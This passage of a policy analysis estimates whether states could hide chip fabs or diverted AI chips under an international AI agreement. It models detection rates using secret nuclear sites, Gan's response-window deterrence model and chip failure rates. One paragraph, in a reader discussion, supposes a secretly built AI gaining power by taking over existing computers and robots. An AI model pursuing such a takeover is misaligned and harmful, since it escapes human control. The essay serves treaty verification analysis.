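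Barnett worries mainly about a new manufacturing method that would not need huge fabs, though he thinks one is unlikely soon. But a secret fab could use an old method. Barnett thinks a loss of control over new chip production would be difficult to reverse. It would also make better algorithms and training methods more dangerous, because more chips would be unmonitored.

The three judgements therefore rest mostly on the difficulty of chipmaking. They are reasonable for a state starting from nothing. But the earlier estimates suggest that a state with working 7 nm fabs could build a small secret line. It is less clear whether that line could stay secret long enough to matter.

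### A simple model of detection

Suppose other states detect secret fabs at a constant rate of h per year, starting on the day construction begins. The chance that a fab is still hidden after T years is then:

chance of staying hidden = e<sup>−hT</sup>

If h is 0.2, a fab stays hidden for five years on average. It has a 37% chance of staying hidden for at least five years and a 20% chance of at least eight.

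The next table adds the fab's output. It assumes that an experienced state takes five years to build the fab and raise its yield, then processes about 2,000 wafers a month at 7 nm with a 20% yield. That gives roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents a year, provided the state also has enough memory and packaging. The table doesn't account for chips that wear out, and all its figures are illustrative.

| Years since work began | H100-equivalents made | Still hidden, h = 0.05 | h = 0.1 | h = 0.2 | h = 0.4 |
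|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 78% | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 6 | 100,000 | 74% | 55% | 30% | 9% |
| 8 | 300,000 | 67% | 45% | 20% | 4% |
| 10 | 500,000 | 61% | 37% | 14% | 2% |
| 15 | 1 million | 47% | 22% | 5% | 0.2% |

If the fab takes B years to prepare and then makes q chips a year, its average output before detection is:

average output = (q/h) × e<sup>−hB</sup>

At h = 0.2, this comes to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The average is misleading, because 63% of such projects would make nothing and the rest would make 500,000 on average. Doubling h to 0.4 cuts the overall average by more than four-fifths, to 34,000, because fewer fabs would reach production and those that did would run for half as long. Better detection therefore cuts average output by a larger share for a slow project than for a quick one.

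The state would also need a secret data centre to house the chips. If other states could find it independently of the fab, at a rate of 0.1 a year from the fifth year, the chance that the whole project was still hidden after eight years would fall from 20% to 15%.

In practice, the detection rate would probably not be constant, since buying tools and putting up a building may attract more attention than running a finished line. Projects also differ in how well they are hidden. Suppose half of all secret fabs have an h of 0.05 and the other half 0.5. After five years, 78% of the first group would still be hidden but only 8% of the second, so about nine in ten of the fabs still hidden would be from the first group. Inspectors who had found several fabs quickly might then wrongly conclude that they would soon find the rest.

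### How long nuclear sites stayed hidden

Nobody has caught a state running a fab in violation of an agreement, so the best evidence on h comes from secret nuclear sites. The four in the table are among the best documented. The start dates are approximate, and each end date is when the site's purpose became known.

| Site | Work began | Purpose known | Years hidden | State of the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
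| Tarmiya, Iraq | 1987 | 1991 | 4 | Partly operating |
| Natanz, Iran | 2000 | 2002 | 2 | Under construction |
| Al Kibar, Syria | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Nearly finished |
| Fordow, Iran | 2006 | 2009 | 3 | Under construction |

Iraq enriched uranium at Tarmiya with calutrons, which use large magnets to separate heavy and light atoms. The United States had used calutrons in the 1940s but later gave them up as inefficient, so few analysts expected another country to try them. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre while Iraqi scientists were developing calutrons in other buildings there. Coalition aircraft bombed Tarmiya in the 1991 Gulf War, but nobody in the coalition knew what the site was for. Inspectors identified the programme only after the war, with help from a defector. Chip inspectors could make a similar mistake if they looked only for fabs with the newest machines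 and ignored older processes such as 28 nm.

An Iranian opposition group publicly revealed Natanz in August 2002. Syria was building a reactor at Al Kibar with North Korean help. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite images but could not tell what it was. Israel then obtained photographs from inside, and its aircraft destroyed the reactor in September 2007. Western intelligence agencies had watched Fordow for some time before the American, British and French leaders announced its existence in September 2009. In three of the four cases, people or documents from inside the programme seem to have mattered at least as much as satellites.

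Dividing four detections by a total of 15 years hidden gives an estimate for h of 0.27 a year. With only four cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, even if the cases were a fair sample.

Counting from the start of each programme, rather than the start of each site, gives a much lower rate. Iraq began its calutron work in 1982, and Iran later admitted that its centrifuge programme dated from 1985. American officials traced Syria's nuclear cooperation with North Korea to about 1997. The three programmes stayed hidden for about 36 years in total, which gives an h of 0.08. This lower rate is more appropriate for a state that first has to develop its own tools in secret, because laboratories are harder to spot than a large construction site.

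Both estimates of h are biased upward because the sample contains only sites that somebody found, and downward because intelligence agencies sometimes knew about a site well before the public did. Inspections have also become stronger since Iraq's programme. A range of 0.08 to 0.27 for h is a reasonable starting point. It gives the illustrative fab a 26–66% chance of staying undetected through the five years of preparation and a 20–61% chance of staying undetected long enough to make 100,000 H100-equivalents.

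### Would a fab be easier to find?

A fab depends on a few toolmakers, and it needs special chemicals and spare parts for as long as it runs. It may also have to run for longer than a bomb programme, because a bomb needs only a small amount of highly enriched uranium, while a small fab might need years to make enough chips for a large cluster. The longer the fab runs, the more likely an employee is to reveal it.

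A chip fab leaves no trace as distinctive as enriched uranium. In 2003 IAEA inspectors found particles of enriched uranium in dust from Iranian sites, which contradicted Iran's account of its work. There are also hundreds of legal fabs in the world, so a state with a large chip industry can give innocent explanations for its engineers, purchases and cleanrooms. A country without any chip industry would find that much harder.

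Two projects described earlier suggest how long secrecy lasts in the chip industry. Journalists reported on Huawei's fab network about a year after its spending on foreign tools began to rise, and on the Shenzhen EUV prototype about six years after the effort behind it began. Neither project broke an international agreement, and no inspectors were looking for them. An agreement would give other governments more access and more reason to look, but a state that was cheating would also have more reason to hide its work.

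*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the IAEA's practice of comparing buildings with their declared designs, and suggests similar checks for hidden rooms in data centres. Inspectors could do the same in declared fabs. The paper also argues that whistleblower programmes and chain-of-custody records, which follow each item from one holder to the next, would still work if a state spread its AI development over many small clusters. Physical searches would be less effective in that case. Whistleblower programmes and custody records would also be useful against secret fabs, because they don't depend on recognising a building from outside.

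Proving a violation can also take years after it is first suspected. After Israel destroyed Al Kibar, Syria cleared the site and denied that it had been a reactor. The IAEA concluded that it very likely had been one only in May 2011, almost four years after the strike. If governments waited as long for a similar finding about a fab, the illustrative line could make almost 400,000 more H100-equivalents in the meantime.

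### Hiding chips that already exist

A state that wanted secret computing power soon would do better to hide some of the chips it already had than to build a secret fab. It would need no chipmaking tools, process engineers or yield improvements, and it could use the chips immediately. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, so diversion on that scale has probably already happened.

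Scher and colleagues do not expect many loose chips to remain once inspectors have catalogued every cluster. Their draft calls for governments to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales and detect new clusters, and it relies partly on whistleblowers. They also consider starting with large clusters and extending the rules to smaller ones as intelligence agencies get better at finding them. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty similarly left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. But phasing in the rules would give states more time to hide chips and set up secret data centres.

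A state could begin even earlier. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it took effect. They may also have AI chips at military sites they don't want foreign inspectors to enter, so even an honest government would have trouble proving that it was hiding nothing. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively concealed its chips, nobody could rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

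The most detailed estimate comes from a supplement on covert projects to *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario that sets out Plan A. The supplement considers a Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal. It estimates with 80% confidence that, even if the United States carried out the plan competently, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median is about 1.5 million before allowing for the chance of detection, and one branch of the scenario assumes about 500,000.

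This range is for diverted chips. One year is far too short to build a fab, so any chips a fab made later would add to this range. The illustrative 7 nm line would need ten years, five to prepare and five to produce, to match the 500,000 chips that the scenario's secret project has on its first day.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, summarises the findings in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), using a hidden share of 1.5%, slightly above the top of the range. He writes that a project with that much computing power would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage. The main reason is that AI progress depends heavily on computing power. A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would have about 0.5% of the computing power that legal AI research used at the start of the deal. Plan A also slows research on algorithms,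 so that fewer improvements leak to secret projects.

The estimate of a decade comes from a model of AI progress rather than an observed project. The forecasters disagreed while writing the scenario and say they are still very uncertain about the estimate. But the comparison with a fab doesn't depend much on that model. If half a million hidden chips would need a decade to become dangerous, a state that first spent a decade making that many in a fab would reach that point even later, unless it could also use better algorithms developed in the meantime.

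### Gan's response window

Detection helps only if other states still have time to act. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how that time changes during an AI pause. In the model, two countries stop improving their AI when one is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes research, the response window is the time the follower needs to reach the level where the leader stopped, minus any delay before the leader can restart. The main example assumes no delay.

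At first the window is 12 months, twice the follower's lag, because most of the follower's progress comes from learning what the leader has already done. That source of progress fades as the follower catches up. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, doubling it every six months under the model's assumptions. A follower that cheats later therefore has more chips for research and takes less time to catch up, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

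Gan's detection model has the same form as the one above. If monitoring produces findings at a rate of m per month, the chance of catching the cheater within a window of w months is:

chance of detection in time = 1 − e<sup>−mw</sup>

The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends on what each country stands to gain. In Gan's example, complying is worth 2.5 to a country before the cost of monitoring, an open race is worth 1.0, and a successful breakout is worth 3.2. A cheater caught in time ends up in the open race. Cheating stops being attractive when the chance of getting caught reaches 32%, because its expected value is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying. If there is less time to catch a cheater, monitoring has to work faster to reach that chance.

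| Months into the pause | Response window, months | Detection rate needed, per year | Would both countries pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.38 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.45 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.53 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.65 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.80 | No |

At the assumed monitoring cost, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, when the window falls below 6.89 months. Halving the cost would extend this to 31.8 months, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. The agreement could last 25.5 months if both countries also committed to the same safety research and could verify it, because cooperation would then be safer and therefore more valuable.

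These dates illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control, and takes the follower's lag and catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements. The model also counts being overtaken as a decisive loss, but in the main example the leader would still reach the most advanced level of AI first, after restarting on schedule. Other assumptions would shorten the window. For example, the window would start at 4.4 months if the follower had as much computing power as the leader.

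The needed rates are all higher than the 0.08 to 0.27 a year from the nuclear cases. At the nuclear rates, monitoring would not deter a country that already had the chips and only had to restart its research.

A fab gives other states much more time to detect it. Gan does not model one, but the same values can illustrate the case. If the state needs six years to build a fab and make its first 100,000 H100-equivalents, a detection rate of 0.06 a year gives a 32% chance of catching it in time. Even the lowest nuclear estimate is above that. A government with these values would therefore not build the fab, but one that tried anyway would have a 68% chance of success. Cutting that chance to 10% would take a detection rate of about 0.38 a year, and more if other states needed time to respond.

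The window shrinks in Gan's model because legal computing power keeps growing. If an agreement stopped the production of AI chips, as the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow, the window would stay roughly constant, but a secret fab would matter more because its chips would be a growing share of the total. A treaty that lets production continue makes secret fabs nearly irrelevant but gives a cheater more legal chips to misuse.

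### How long do hidden chips last?

A hidden stock of chips loses value even if nobody finds it. There is little evidence on how fast this happens, partly because companies usually replace AI chips before they fail. IFP estimates that chips remain competitive in frontier training for roughly four years, but under an agreement that stopped newer chips from appearing, obsolescence would matter much less than physical failure.

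Meta's Llama 3.1 training run gives a rough idea of how often AI chips fail. Faults in the processors or their memory caused about half of its unexpected interruptions, at a rate that would affect roughly 9% of the chips each year. Technicians can fix some of these faults, so the share of chips lost for good may be smaller, but old chips probably fail more often than Meta's new ones.

If a state lost 9% of its chips a year and could not replace them, a hidden stock of 100,000 would fall to about 64,000 after five years and 41,000 after ten. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one reader guessed that most AI chips break after about five years of use and pointed out that this would badly hurt a secret project with no source of new chips.

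A small fab would solve that problem. Keeping 100,000 H100-equivalents running would take about 9,000 new ones a year at a 9% loss rate, or 20,000 if every chip lasted exactly five years. Making that many at 7 nm with a 20% yield would take about 190 to 430 wafers a month. Even the smallest line on which engineers could realistically learn a 7 nm process could produce that many. The two ways of cheating therefore complement each other, because diverted chips provide computing power immediately and a fab could later replace those that are lost.

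### Short agreements and long ones

Under an agreement lasting less than about five years, a secret fab is a poor investment. Even an experienced state that copied its own production line and could get every tool would need an estimated three to five and a half years to reach useful yields. If the state expected the agreement to end soon, it could wait, or leave openly and use its declared fabs.

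Plan A would last longer, from 2029 to 2040, but a secret fab would still matter little. If work began in 2029 and production in 2034, the fab could make about 600,000 H100-equivalents by 2040. If legal computing power grew from 200 million H100-equivalents at the plan's pace, it would reach roughly 20 billion by 2033. The fab's total output by 2040 would be about 0.003% of that.

The answer changes if an agreement removes most of the world's chipmaking. A reader in the same discussion proposed destroying advanced fabs, EUV machines and many existing chips. The reader guessed, without giving a calculation, that if the deal then collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train cutting-edge AI again. That estimate is plausible if every EUV machine and the knowledge behind it disappeared, but it is probably too long for 7 nm chips if some DUV machines and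 experienced engineers survived.

A member of the AI Futures Project replied that such a plan might be as good as Plan A but would be more vulnerable to secret projects. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips gives little advantage when the legal stock is enormous, but it could be decisive when almost nobody else has chips, especially if the agreement lasts long enough for the secret project to improve its algorithms.

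The reader disagreed for two reasons. First, governments that had destroyed their own EUV machines would clearly be serious, and espionage would have a better than 70% chance of uncovering a secret project, which they would then probably bomb. If that means 70% within ten years, it implies an h of 0.12, within the range from the nuclear cases. Second, the reader thought a secretly built AI would have trouble gaining power in a world with few computers or robots, because it would first have to build factories that others could see. Under Plan A, it could try to take over existing computers and robots. This is a good reason not to judge the danger by the number of hidden chips alone.

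Over several decades, even a small fab could build up a significant share of the world's computing power. Suppose an agreement stopped all legal production when the world had 45 million H100-equivalents, and 9% of all chips failed each year. After 20 years, about 7.4 million of the legal chips would still work. A secret fab that had made 100,000 a year for the last 15 of those years would have about 820,000 working chips, or one for every nine legal ones.

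But the fab would have had to stay hidden for all 20 years, and at the nuclear rates, the chance of that is between 0.5% and 19%. One secret fab is therefore unlikely to last through a long agreement. The greater danger is that states would have many opportunities to start one during the agreement, and each fab would need to stay hidden for only six to ten years to be useful. As the legal stock shrank, a fab that started late would also need to make fewer chips to matter.

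Better algorithms would reduce the number of chips a state needs. If the computing power needed for a task fell threefold a year, the rate used earlier, a state could soon manage with a few hidden chips and would have no reason to build a fab. If restrictions on research slowed the fall to 1.5-fold a year, a task that takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today would still take about 13,000 after five years and 1,700 after ten. The member of the AI Futures Project imagined a similar pace, a ten- to hundredfold improvement over about a decade, for a secret project in a world without a chip industry.

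At the slower pace, the illustrative line could make 13,000 H100-equivalents in less than two months. A fab would then be useful mainly to a state that had not kept back enough existing chips, or had lost them because inspectors found them or they wore out. If the initial search for chips was thorough, most states could be in that position ten years into an agreement.
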